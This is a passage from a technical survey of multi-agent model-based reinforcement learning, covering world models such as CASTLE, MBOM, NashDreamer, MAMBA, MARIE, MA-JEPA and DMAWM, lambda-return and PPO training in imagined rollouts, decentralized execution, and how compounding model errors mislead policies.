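*Dreaming of Others* is a proposal and reports no experiments. Leroy-Stone plans to use simple particle environments to check whether the two parts separate. The cooking game Overcooked-AI would test coordination with unseen partners, and Melting Pot would test a wider range of social situations.

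### Predicting the consequences of each action

*Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CASTLE, which predicts the consequences of each action an agent could take, including how other agents would respond. CASTLE is designed for agents that learn independently, without a central critic or messages.

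They built the training data for its semantic-social model by restarting a simulator:

1. They restored a recorded state and picked one agent and one of its five actions.
2. They drew policies for all agents from a collection that ranged from random to expert.
3. The chosen agent took the chosen action while the others followed their policies. Everyone then followed their policies for four more steps.
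4. They repeated this four times for each action and averaged the results.

This takes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 simulator steps for each agent in each recorded state. The model takes an agent's local history and a candidate action, and learns to predict progress on the task, distances to relevant objects and agents, events such as collisions, and the return over the five steps. It encodes these predictions in a short vector for each action.

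If agent A mostly went when agent B was far away, ordinary recordings make going look safer than it is. Restarting from the same state and varying only A's first action removes this bias. The model still averages over the other agents' behaviour, but over a varied collection of policies instead of one partner's recent habits.

CASTLE does not train policies in imagined rollouts. Each agent learns from real interaction with independent PPO, and a small trainable network turns the model's predictions into a correction to the policy:

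$$\pi(k) \propto \pi_{base}(k)\, \exp(\alpha_n u_k)$$

Here $u_k$ is the learned score for action $k$. The weight $\alpha_n$ falls from 0.1 to zero over the first 244 updates, or about a million steps. A second frozen model, an RSSM trained on local trajectories, supplies context to the actor throughout training.

Martinez and colleagues tested CASTLE with 30 seeds on three particle tasks. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Adversary, two agents know which landmark is the target, and an opponent tries to infer it from their behaviour. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to an expert reference.

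| | Tag | Spread | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline on each task | 78.1 | 86.1 | 105.5 |
| CASTLE, pretrained on the other two tasks | 72.4 | 84.7 | 105.2 |
| CASTLE, plus random play on the same task | 72.2 | 81.5 | 103.4 |
| CASTLE, plus random and intermediate play on the same task | 88.7 | 92.6 | 105.8 |

CASTLE beat the best baseline only after pretraining on reasonably skilled play of the same task. The baselines had no such pretraining, and the comparison counts only the steps taken after it. The result therefore shows that prior experience of a task can help independent learners, but not that CASTLE needs less interaction overall.

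In Martinez and colleagues' accuracy test, the model's predicted distances for the five actions had almost no correlation with the true ones on Tag and Spread when pretraining excluded the target task. This suggests that the model's knowledge does not transfer, although they interpret the small gap on Spread between pretraining with and without the task as a sign that it does. The gap may be small because the policy learned to make do without useful predictions.

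Removing the correction also caused a temporary drop in performance on Spread after about a million steps, in all 30 runs. But keeping it on permanently did worse than phasing it out. The correction's predictions come from a frozen model and a fixed collection of policies, so they probably become less relevant as the agents improve.

### Opponents

An opponent can benefit when an agent predicts its behaviour wrongly. Suppose an agent predicts from past rounds of rock-paper-scissors that its opponent plays rock 60% of the time, so it always plays paper. The opponent can switch to scissors and win every round until the agent updates its prediction enough to stop playing paper.

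There is little evidence on how learned world models perform against such opponents. Deihim and colleagues tested MATWM on games with partly conflicting interests, such as Chicken, but they scored the average reward of all agents and left competitive settings to future work. CASTLE was tested on Tag and Adversary, but only against opponents from the same training run.

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model fitted to an opponent's past actions always lags behind an opponent that is still learning. Its system, MBOM, tries to anticipate the opponent's improvement. MBOM uses an action-conditioned environment model to search for the opponent's best responses to the agent's current policy, then fine-tunes its prediction of the opponent on those responses. Repeating this gives a series of predictions, ranging from one that assumes the opponent carries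 on as before to one that assumes it has reasoned several steps ahead.

MBOM weights these predictions by how well they explain the opponent's real actions. If the level-0 prediction gave the latest action a probability of 0.2 and the level-1 prediction gave it 0.6, equal starting weights would become 25% and 75%. MBOM also smooths the weights over time.

In one experiment, the agent was a goalkeeper facing a shooter in a football simulator. Some shooters had fixed policies, some kept learning with PPO, and some also predicted the goalkeeper's actions. The win rates, in percent, were as follows.

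| | Fixed | Learning | Learning and predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Meta-MAPG, which learns how to adapt | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| PPO | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |

Without the imagined improvements, MBOM did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the others. This is good evidence that anticipating change helped. But MBOM needs to observe the full state and the opponent's actions, and it assumes the opponent's reward is known. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) also models each opponent separately and uses the less accurate models for fewer steps of a rollout.

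In many games, an agent can't see all of its opponent's observations and actions. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for assuming full access to opponents' trajectories during play and that actions always reveal intentions. The second assumption fails in poker, for example, when a player bluffs to mislead opponents about their intention.

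*NashDreamer* trains policies for both players together instead of predicting a particular opponent. Its world model receives both players' observations and actions during training, and both policies learn in the same imagined game, each from its own player's history. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy may win less against a weak opponent than one tailored to that opponent, but in a two-player zero-sum game no opponent can exploit it.

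Hidden information also affects where rollouts can start. In Battleship, the chance that a ship lies in a given square depends on the opponent's current placement strategy, but a mid-game position from an old recording reflects an earlier strategy. NashDreamer therefore starts every imagined game from the beginning, which takes a lot of computation when games are long.

The main measure is NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to their best response. It is zero at an equilibrium. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, NashDreamer reached the final NashConv of its model-free counterpart with about a quarter as much interaction with the real game. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, its final NashConv was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the counterpart. In Battleship, it lowered NashConv with one policy-learning method (0.82 against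 1.02) and made no difference with another (1.17 against 1.16). The Goofspiel and Battleship figures are estimates that may understate the true values, because they come from trained opponents instead of an exact search.

In Leduc poker, played with six cards, NashDreamer with its default settings did worse than learning without a world model. The first deal has 30 equally likely outcomes, and distinguishing them adds 1.1 × ln 30, or about 3.7 nats, to the two KL terms. Failing to distinguish them adds less than that to the prediction losses, because the rewards and observations in this game are small numbers. Lower KL weights fixed most of the problem, but the model still sometimes generated deals in which both players held the same card, because it samples its latent variables independently.

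*NashDreamer* also argues that a strong opponent would deliberately choose actions that a policy-absorbing model predicts badly. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors test, such a model mispredicted only the rewards, with an average error of about 1.0, but no opponent tried to exploit those errors.

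## From imagined rollouts to policies

A world model predicts what follows from the agents' actions. In most multi-agent systems, a separate actor learns to choose those actions by practising in imagined rollouts. MARIE uses recorded battles only to train the world model, so its policies learn exclusively from imagined trajectories and the rewards that the model predicts for them.

### One round of practice

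Once they have updated their world models, MAMBA, MARIE and MA-JEPA train their policies in roughly the same way.

1. The algorithm draws a recorded moment from the replay buffer and encodes what every agent observed, so the rollout starts from a situation that really occurred.
2. Each agent's current policy gives a probability to every action that the model predicts to be legal. The algorithm samples one action per agent.
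3. The world model takes the joint action and predicts each agent's next latent state or observation, the reward, and whether the episode continues.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the rollout reaches its horizon.
5. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm computes a target return for every step.
6. It moves the critic's estimates towards these targets. It also makes an action more likely if the return exceeded the critic's estimate, and less likely if the return fell short.

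When the latent state includes a memory, starting a rollout requires more than one observation. MATWM therefore runs its model over a window of recorded observations and actions before each rollout. MA-JEPA replays 192 recorded steps to rebuild the memory and uses the next 64 as starting points. With a horizon of 5 steps, one recorded sequence yields up to 320 imagined steps. MA-JEPA re-encodes the recorded steps after every model update because the new weights map the same observations to different latent states.

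The starting points of imagined rollouts determine which situations the agents practise. MATWM draws starting points uniformly from its buffer, whereas MA-JEPA draws half uniformly and half with a preference for recent experience. Old starting points add variety, but recent ones are closer to what the current team will encounter.

MA-JEPA also treats the predicted action mask as a set of probabilities. If the model gives an attack a 30% chance of being legal, the attack is available in about 30% of such cases. Only the starting point of an imagined rollout has a recorded mask, so later steps use predicted ones.

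### The lambda-return

A rollout usually stops long before the battle is over, so adding up its rewards would leave out most of the return, often including the reward for winning. The critic's estimate has to stand in for everything after the horizon. The lambda-return combines this estimate with the predicted rewards. In the notation of Kaplowitz and colleagues, with the superscripts for agents left out, it is

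$$G_t = r_{t+1} + c_{t+1}\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}\big], \qquad G_H = V(s_H).$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the predicted reward for the action at step $t$, and $V$ is the critic's estimate. The continuation factor $c_{t+1}$ combines the discount factor with the predicted probability that the episode continues. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state.

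Suppose three Stalkers practise for three steps. The model predicts rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a continuation factor of 0.99 at each step. The critic's values for the three successor states are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The calculation starts at the end:

$$\begin{aligned} G_2 &= 1 + 0.99 \times 0.8 = 1.792 \\ G_1 &= 0.5 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 1.2 + 0.95 \times 1.792) = 2.245 \\ G_0 &= 0 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 1.0 + 0.95 \times 2.245) = 2.161 \end{aligned}$$

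The first action earned no reward, perhaps because the Stalkers were only moving into range, but its return is high because of what followed.

With $\lambda = 0$, the first return would be 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.99, which depends on the critic's estimate after a single step. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be 2.251, which uses all three predicted rewards and only the last of the critic's values. A low $\lambda$ makes training depend on a critic that is still learning, while a high $\lambda$ makes it depend more on the model's later predictions and on which actions and outcomes the rollout happened to sample.

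The continuation factor greatly reduces the return when defeat is likely. If the model predicted that the team would probably be dead after the second step and set that factor to 0.1, the first return would fall from 2.161 to 0.686. MA-JEPA also multiplies the loss at each step by the continuation factors so far, so steps after a likely ending hardly affect the policy.

### Updating the actors

The actor's update depends on whether an action did better than expected. The usual measure is the advantage, $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$. If the critic's estimate for the starting state above is 1.5, the first advantage is 0.661.

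The simplest update rule, Reinforce, minimizes $-A_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ while treating the advantage as a constant. This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Egorov and Shpilman found that PPO worked better than Reinforce in multi-agent environments, and used it in MAMBA. PPO compares the new policy with the one that generated the rollout:

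$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{new}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{actor} = -\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

MA-JEPA uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the old policy fired at a Zealot with probability 20% and the advantage was positive, the loss rewards raising that probability to 24% but no further. If the advantage was negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 16%.

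On the first update from a fresh rollout, the two policies are the same, so the ratio is 1 and PPO has the same gradient as Reinforce. Clipping can therefore only help in later updates on the same rollouts. MA-JEPA makes five actor and five critic updates on each imagined batch. Without clipping, five updates could move the policy far from the one that produced the data. Clipping probably also helps in a team because each agent's return depends on teammates whose policies change at the same time.

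Resampling action masks when a batch is reused can change the ratio of new to old action probabilities even if the policy has not changed. Suppose the actor has no preference among five legal actions, so each has a probability of 20%. If a newly sampled mask allowed six, each probability would drop to 16.7%, and the ratio would be 0.83 instead of 1. MA-JEPA avoids this by storing the masks with the rollout.

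### Why not differentiate through the model?

A neural world model offers another way to train the actor. Its predictions are differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how a small change in an action would change a later reward. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r_{t+k}}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial r_{t+k}}{\partial s_{t+k}} \, \frac{\partial s_{t+k}}{\partial s_{t+k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}} \, \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}.$$

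Gradients through the dynamics model give the direction in which to change the action, while Reinforce and PPO only use how well the sampled action did. However, Egorov and Shpilman found that these gradients hurt MAMBA's performance, so they left them out. They suggest this is probably because the dynamics model is noisy in multi-agent environments.

Noise would matter because each factor in the formula is an estimate, and the errors multiply. If every step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.3, 14 steps magnify it about 39 times. A change in one Stalker's action also affects its teammates' predicted states, and therefore their later actions. In StarCraft, the actions and MAMBA's latents are discrete, so the gradient also has to pass through the biased straight-through estimator at every step.

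A model can predict the right reward for the actions it has seen and still be badly wrong about how the reward changes when its inputs change slightly. This second error does not affect PPO, because PPO needs only the predicted returns.

### MATWM's return to Reinforce

Deihim and colleagues train MATWM's actors in the style of DreamerV3. The loss is essentially Reinforce with two additions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{actor} = -\,\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{G_t - V(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\right) \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \eta\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

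The scale $S$ is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns in the batch. If these are 12 and 2, an advantage of 0.661 becomes 0.066. Dividing by $S$ means that tasks with large rewards don't need a different learning rate. The floor of 1 matters when rewards are rare, because if all returns lie within 0.1 of each other, the differences may be mostly noise, and dividing by 0.1 would make that noise ten times larger. The second addition is the entropy $H$, which rewards the policy for keeping several actions likely so that it doesn't stop exploring too early.

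MATWM's critic minimizes its squared error from the lambda-return. A second squared-error term keeps the critic close to a slowly moving average of its own past weights, which prevents its estimates from jumping after each batch.

Deihim and colleagues hypothesize that this style of training uses data more efficiently than the PPO-style training in MAMBA and MARIE, because MATWM updates both its world model and its agents after every real step. This reasoning concerns how often to train, not which loss is better, since an algorithm can also use PPO with frequent updates. None of MATWM's ablations changes the loss, so its results do not contradict Egorov and Shpilman's finding that PPO beat Reinforce in MAMBA.

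### What the critic receives

Agents do not need the critic after training, so it can use information from the whole team. MAMBA's critic applies attention to all agents' latent states. MARIE's critic receives the predicted observations of the other agents as well as the agent's own. Their world models don't predict the true global state, so neither critic can use it, whereas MAPPO's critic can on SMAC. Egorov and Shpilman point to studies in which such extra information made policy updates noisier, so its absence may do little harm.

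In *Aligning Credit for Multi-Agent Cooperation via Model-based Counterfactual Imagination*, Chai, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider this a real gap. They argue that MAMBA's latent states may contain only local information because each one learns to reconstruct a single agent's observation. Their system, MACD, keeps MAMBA's separate latent states and communication block, but a central network uses all the latents together to predict the global state, the team's reward and the continuation factor.

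MACD also uses the model to work out how much each agent contributed. When three Stalkers earn a shared reward, an advantage computed from that reward may encourage all three actions, including a useless one. MACD runs a second rollout from the same state, in which one agent takes a default action and its teammates' actions stay the same. If the estimated return is 2.2 with one Stalker's shot and 1.3 without it, the shot gets credit for 0.9, whereas it would get none if both returns were 2.2.

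Such a comparison is hard to make in the real environment, which would have to return to exactly the same state. In a world model, it requires one extra rollout per agent. Chai and colleagues prove that this update rule maximizes the team's objective, but in practice the credit depends on how well the model predicts what follows the default action. They mention a vector of zeros as a possible default. If no agent ever takes that action, the recordings contain no examples of its effects.

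MATWM has no central critic. It generates a separate rollout for each agent, and these rollouts diverge. After five steps, a Zealot may be dead in one Stalker's rollout but alive and under attack in another's. A critic that combined the two rollouts would learn values for states and actions that could not occur together.

Each MATWM agent has its own critic, which takes the agent's teammates into account only through their predicted actions. Deihim and colleagues call this a semi-centralized critic.

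MA-JEPA's central critic also learns from recorded rewards. An extra loss, with a weight of 0.3, compares its estimates with returns that combine real rewards from the replay buffer with current imagined returns. Errors in the reward predictor therefore affect the critic less. However, the recorded rewards resulted from the actions of earlier policies, so these targets lag behind when the team improves.

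### Rollouts as an input to value estimates

Value-based methods such as QMIX have no actor to train, so they use imagined rollouts differently. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces MBVD, in which agents estimate the value of the current state partly from imagined future latent states. These states give the estimate more information about what may happen next.

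*Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings* (Wang and Meger, 2026) builds on the same idea in its system, MMSA. One imagined step works as follows.

1. A recurrent network summarizes the team's past observations and actions. From this summary, the model infers a latent state for the whole team, and the agents' networks choose a joint action.
2. One encoder turns the latent state into an embedding. Another combines this embedding with the joint action.
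3. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compact random code for its inputs, predicts the embeddings for the next step. The predicted state embedding serves as the next latent state.
4. A second autoencoder produces the summary for the next step from these predictions, and the process repeats.

At the end of the rollout, MMSA combines all the latent states into one vector. The mixing network estimates the team's value $Q_{tot}$ from this vector, the global state and each agent's own value. MMSA drops the mixing network after training, so each agent acts on its own observations and past actions. *VDFD* (Wang and Meger, 2023), an earlier system, also combines value decomposition with a world model, and separates the parts of the dynamics that depend on the agents' actions from those that don't.

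A poor rollout probably does less damage in MMSA than in an actor-critic design such as MAMBA, where a wrongly predicted reward directly changes which actions the policy prefers. In MMSA, the rollout is only one input to the value estimate. If that estimate is trained on recorded rewards, as in QMIX, the mixing network can learn to give an unhelpful rollout little weight. But the agents benefit from imagination only indirectly. They still have to learn which actions are good from real transitions, so they may learn less from each recorded step than agents trained on imagined rollouts.

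### Planning when it is time to act

All the systems above use their rollouts only before deployment. A planner instead uses the model to look ahead each time the agents act. MAZero (2024) does this for teams by extending MuZero, a single-agent system that learned to play Go and chess.

MuZero-style planning starts from the current latent state and builds a tree of possible futures. Each pass through the tree follows actions that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the branch, the model predicts the result of one more action, and a value network estimates the return from there. The search then updates the values of all the actions along the branch. After a fixed number of passes, it chooses an action that did well, and the policy network learns to imitate the search's choices.

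The number of possible joint actions makes tree search difficult for a team. On 3s5z, the first level of the tree could have 1.5 billion branches, so a search with 100 passes can try only a tiny sample of them. Deihim and colleagues say that MAZero requires a lot of computation and scales poorly with more agents or larger action spaces. A search over joint actions also needs the whole team's information in one place, unless every agent receives the same information and repeats the same search.

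M3W (Zhao et al., 2025, *Learning and Planning Multi-Agent Tasks via an MoE-Based World Model*) also plans with predicted rollouts instead of relying directly on an explicit policy. It uses one model to learn many robot tasks, including 14 for pairs of robotic hands. Planning is attractive here because the agents can evaluate actions for the current task without needing a single policy that fits every task.

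Planning can improve on a policy in an unusual situation, but it takes time at every step, whereas a trained actor needs only one pass through a network. MAMBA, MATWM and MA-JEPA run part of their world models after deployment without planning. They use that part only to turn the latest observation and the agent's history into a latent state.

### When the actor's input changes at deployment

The model supplies the actor's input in an imagined rollout, but in the real environment the agent has to build that input from its own observations and any messages it receives. If the two inputs differ, a policy that succeeds in imagination may fail in the real environment, even when the model predicts that environment well.

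Suppose a Zealot is hidden from one Stalker but visible to two others. If the first Stalker's imagined latent state includes the Zealot's position, the actor can learn to move towards the Zealot just in time to help. But if the real latent state contains only what that Stalker has observed, the actor lacks the information to time that move.

MAMBA avoids this mismatch by keeping the messages. On 3s5z, each agent receives 1,120 bits and seven actions at every step. The real and imagined latents then depend on the same kinds of information, but the agents need one another's messages to act. *Efficient Information Sharing for Training Decentralized Multi-Agent World Models* (Zeng and Zhang, 2025) therefore describes MAMBA as centralized execution. It contrasts MAMBA with MABL, a later system based on MAMBA, whose agents use global information when training the world model but not when acting.

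Chai and colleagues call MACD's approach "centralized imagination with decentralized execution", but its actors also receive latent states that depend on the communication block. According to the paper's equations, an agent still needs its teammates' latents and actions from the previous step.

MARIE uses little of its world model during execution. Its actor takes reconstructed observations as input in real battles as well as in imagination, so a deployed agent needs only the tokenizer and the actor, not the transformer or the Perceiver. Zhang and colleagues criticize MAMBA and MAZero for tying their policies too closely to their world models, which slows the agents down. MARIE's reconstructed observations, however, describe only the current moment, while a latent state also summarizes the past. A MARIE agent that loses sight of a Zealot therefore cannot use the transformer's memory to recall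 where the Zealot was.

### Training a shared model to match local ones

In *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present DMAWM, which aims to let agents act alone while keeping their memories. They argue that combining information from different agents creates spurious correlations between the agents' latent states. In the example above, the Stalkers' imagined latents would always agree about the hidden Zealot, although in a real battle they might not.

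DMAWM divides the model into agent modules and a shared environment module. Each agent module turns one agent's local information into a latent state, without messages. The environment module models how the agents affect one another. It is trained to match the separate latent states that the agent modules produced during real interaction, so it learns to predict the latent state each agent's module would produce next.

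The environment module generates the latent states that the actors train on during imagination, but only the agent modules and actors run during execution. If a Zealot was hidden from a Stalker in the recordings, the Stalker's target latent contained no direct observation of it, so the environment module learns to generate latents without that observation.

This works only as well as the environment module imitates the agent modules. The actor receives latents from one network in training and from another after deployment, so training does not prepare it for any remaining difference between them.

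MA-JEPA uses the same local network in both cases. In imagination, an embedding $\hat{e}_{t+1}^i$ from its training-only joint predictor simply replaces the encoded observation:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{real:} \quad & z_{t+1}^i \sim q\big(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}^i,\, E(o_{t+1}^i)\big) \\ \text{imagined:} \quad & \hat{z}_{t+1}^i \sim q\big(\cdot \mid \hat{h}_{t+1}^i,\, \hat{e}_{t+1}^i\big) \end{aligned}$$

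Here $E$ is the encoder and $q$ is the posterior. In both cases the memory $h$ comes from the agent's own earlier latents and actions. Policy learning sends no gradients into the world model, so it cannot distort the predictions it depends on.

The two inputs to the posterior can still differ. Suppose a Zealot under fire dies 70% of the time. A real embedding describes either a dead Zealot or a living one, but the joint predictor outputs a single vector, and its prediction losses may train it to output something between the two. The posterior would then receive an embedding unlike any it gets from real observations. Kaplowitz and colleagues acknowledge that matching embeddings entry by entry does not make the real and imagined distributions equal.

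They partly address this with an alignment loss, the KL divergence between the posterior given the real embedding and the posterior given the predicted one, with the recorded history held fixed. In the example, this loss is lowest when the predicted embedding leads the posterior to give 70% probability to codes for a dead Zealot and 30% to codes for a living one. The loss has a weight of only 0.05, against 2 for the main embedding loss, and it compares the posteriors only on average over the recorded data.

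### What each agent needs after training

The table compares what a deployed agent has to run and what it needs from its teammates.

| System | The agent runs | Needed from teammates |
|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | Its own copy of the world model, and the actor | Latents and actions from the previous step |
| MARIE | Tokenizer and actor | Nothing |
| MATWM | Encoder, transformer, teammate predictor and actor | Nothing |
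| DMAWM | Agent module and actor | Nothing |
| MA-JEPA | Encoder, local transformer, posterior and actor | Nothing |
| MMSA | Its own value network | Nothing |

In CASTLE, the system from Martinez and colleagues that learns from real interaction, each agent similarly updates its own copy of the frozen RSSM using only its own observations and actions.

MAMBA's design makes sense for robots with a reliable radio link, since an agent can learn from a message about an enemy it cannot observe. If messages may get lost, the other designs are safer. MARIE's agents need the least computation of the actor-critic systems, but agents with a recurrent or transformer memory are better suited to tasks where the current observation leaves out information the agent needs.

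The agents that act alone in these systems still learn from shared data. Zeng and Zhang study what happens when each agent has to train its own world model and policy. They tried two ways of sharing information during training:

- Agents pool their recorded experience to train their latent dynamics and their predictors of rewards, endings and legal actions. Each agent trains its decoders only on its own experience.
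- Agents train their world models separately but pool their imagined rollouts, and every actor and critic learns from the common pool.

Both methods did much better on SMAC than training without communication, and on some maps they beat a version in which all agents shared one model. Zeng and Zhang suggest that separate models can specialize and are less prone to overfitting. When they limited how much the agents could share, a fairly small amount of selected data worked about as well as unlimited sharing, or better.

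Unlike shared observations, shared rollouts contain latent states, and separately trained models may use the same code for different situations. A code that means "enemy nearby" in one agent's model could mean something else to another agent's actor. The agents start with identical weights, which should help at first, but the meanings of their codes could diverge as each model learns from its own experience.

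## How model errors grow and mislead the policy

An actor trained in imagined rollouts learns whatever earns reward there, even if the real environment would respond differently. Some prediction errors occur because partners have changed their behaviour since the data was recorded, as in the doorway example. The failures below can happen even when partners behave as they did in the recordings.

### Compounding error

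World models mostly learn to predict one step ahead from recorded inputs. In an imagined rollout, the input is the model's own previous output. If the model places a Zealot slightly too far left at step 3, step 4 starts from that wrong position, and the training data contained no inputs with this kind of error.

More agents means more predictions that can go wrong. Suppose the model predicts each agent's next step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. For one agent, a 15-step rollout is free of error with probability 0.99^15, or 0.86. With eight agents, the same rollout requires 120 correct predictions, and the probability falls to 0.99^120, or 0.30. Getting back to 0.86 would require each prediction to be correct with probability 0.9987. Cutting the rollout to 5 steps, with accuracy still at 0.99, would raise the probability to 0.67.

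The agents usually share weights and often observe the same enemies, so their errors tend to coincide, and assuming independence is too pessimistic. If all eight always went wrong together, the probability would still be 0.86. But the assumption is also too optimistic, because one wrong prediction makes the next more likely to be wrong.

The size of the errors matters too. As a rough model, let each step add a new error δ and multiply the existing error by a factor L. After H steps the error is

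$$e_H = \delta \, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With δ = 0.01 and L = 0.8, the error levels off at about 0.05. With L = 1.2, it is 0.07 after 5 steps and 0.72 after 15. A model with the same one-step accuracy can therefore be good enough in a stable environment but useless where small differences are magnified, such as when a robot is about to fall over. In StarCraft, this magnification can be sudden. An agent can attack an enemy at distance 5.9 but not at 6.1, so a small position error can change what the agent is able to do.

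When model errors build up over a rollout, its late steps train the policy on situations that would not have occurred in the real environment. They also affect what the policy learns at early steps, because the lambda-return for an early step includes rewards predicted for later ones.

### Predictions that contradict one another

In MAMBA and MARIE, one Stalker can imagine that a Zealot is dead while another imagines that it is alive, which makes coordination look less useful than it is.

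Suppose two Stalkers plan to retreat if the Zealot has died and fire again if it has survived. They get a reward of 1 if they take the same action and 0 otherwise. In the real game both can see the Zealot, so the plan always gets 1. In imagination, with the earlier 70% chance of a dead Zealot, separate samples agree only 58% of the time, so the plan averages 0.58. Training would therefore favor a cautious alternative with a reward of 0.7 in both settings.

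An error measure that scores each agent separately would miss this problem, since each prediction may be perfectly plausible by itself.

DIMA avoids contradictions by deriving all observations from one predicted state. In MA-JEPA, Kaplowitz and colleagues remove some of them by averaging the joint model's predictions of reward and continuation over the team and giving every agent the average. The agents then have the same predictions of the reward and of whether the battle continues, but they still sample their latent states separately, so their predictions about the Zealot can conflict.

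### Illegal actions

On 2c_vs_64zg, where the enemies are 64 Zerglings, each agent has up to 70 actions. If 5 are legal and the predicted mask wrongly allows each of the other 65 independently with probability 1%, it allows at least one illegal action on 48% of steps. If 5 of 14 actions were legal, as could happen on 3s5z, the figure would be 9%.

The game never carries out illegal actions, so the recordings contain no examples of their effects. The model may therefore predict that an attack on a distant Zergling causes damage, as most recorded attacks do. The actor can then learn to put, say, 80% of its probability on that attack. In the real game, the true mask removes the attack and the remaining 20% is rescaled to sum to 100% across the legal actions. The agent then chooses among actions it hardly learned to compare during training.

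A mask can also be wrong in the other direction. If it hides a legal attack, the agent gets no practice with that attack.

Zhang and colleagues note that a world model can easily produce absurd masks on this map. They take MARIE's median win rate there, 23.6% against 7.7% for MAMBA, as proof that MARIE predicts more accurately. Win rate is at best indirect evidence of prediction accuracy. MARIE's win rate also had a standard deviation of 14.3 points over four seeds, and the policy received different inputs on this map than on others, including the agent's identity and last action.

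MA-JEPA samples the mask from predicted probabilities, so the policy can sometimes practice an attack with a 40% predicted chance of being legal. A 50% cutoff would always exclude that attack, but it would also exclude illegal attacks with low predicted probabilities, which sampling sometimes lets through. If 65 illegal attacks each have a predicted probability of 1%, sampling allows at least one of them on 48% of steps.

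### Wrong rewards

In the earlier lambda-return example, the last predicted reward was 1 and the first return was 2.161. If the model had predicted 1.3 instead, the first return would have been about 2.43, an increase of 0.27. Most of the error reaches the first return because each step back multiplies it by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

An error of this size can reverse what the actor learns. If the critic's estimate for the starting state were 2.3, the correct advantage would be −0.14 and training would make the action less likely, but the inflated reward would raise the advantage to +0.13 and training would make the action more likely.

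Random reward errors partly cancel over many rollouts, but systematic ones do not. Suppose the model overestimates the reward by 0.01 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimates for long episodes are about 1 too high, since 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. This error makes longer episodes look better than shorter ones, so it can change the policy unless all episodes have the same length. In StarCraft, a team could learn to stall, although running out of time counts as a defeat.

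### Policies that exploit the model

Training could encounter the errors described so far by chance. Kaplowitz and colleagues also warn that a policy may exploit predictions that do not match the real environment. Training searches for actions with high predicted returns, which can include both good actions and actions whose returns the model overestimates.

Suppose 14 actions are equally good and the model's estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the action with the highest estimate looks 0.51 better than it is. With 70 actions, the average overestimate rises to 0.71. Teams have far more joint actions than this, and most of them never occur in the data. The agents choose separately and cannot search them all, but they can still drift towards a joint action whose value the model overestimates.

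Model errors differ from ordinary noise because the model stays fixed while the policy trains. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MAMBA made four policy updates of five epochs each after every round of model training, and MARIE made up to 30 updates. The same error can therefore reinforce the same action many times before new data arrives.

Real interaction corrects some of these mistakes. When the agents try an overrated action in a real battle, it fails, the failure enters the replay buffer, and the model learns from it. This uses real environment steps but needs no special mechanism. Pessimistic mistakes last longer. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is bad, the agents stop trying it, and no new data corrects the prediction. All these methods reward entropy in the policy, which keeps some chance that the agents will try the action anyway.

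Without new interaction neither kind of mistake gets corrected, which is why methods that learn only from recordings often penalize uncertain predictions.

### A bound on the damage

How much can model error cost? Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound for a single agent:

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[ \frac{2\gamma\, r_{max}\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} \right]$$

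Here $\eta[\pi]$ is the policy's return in the real environment, $\hat\eta[\pi]$ is its return in the model, and $r_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ and the policy change $\epsilon_\pi$ are total variation distances, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The policy change is measured between the current policy and the one that collected the data.

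If the bracketed term is small, a policy that does well in the model must also do well in the real environment. Any improvement in the model that is larger than this term guarantees an improvement in the real environment.

The trouble is the square in the denominator. After $t$ steps, the predicted distribution of states can be off by up to $t\,\epsilon_m$. Adding this up over an endless episode, with discounting, gives

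$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, t\, \epsilon_m = \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

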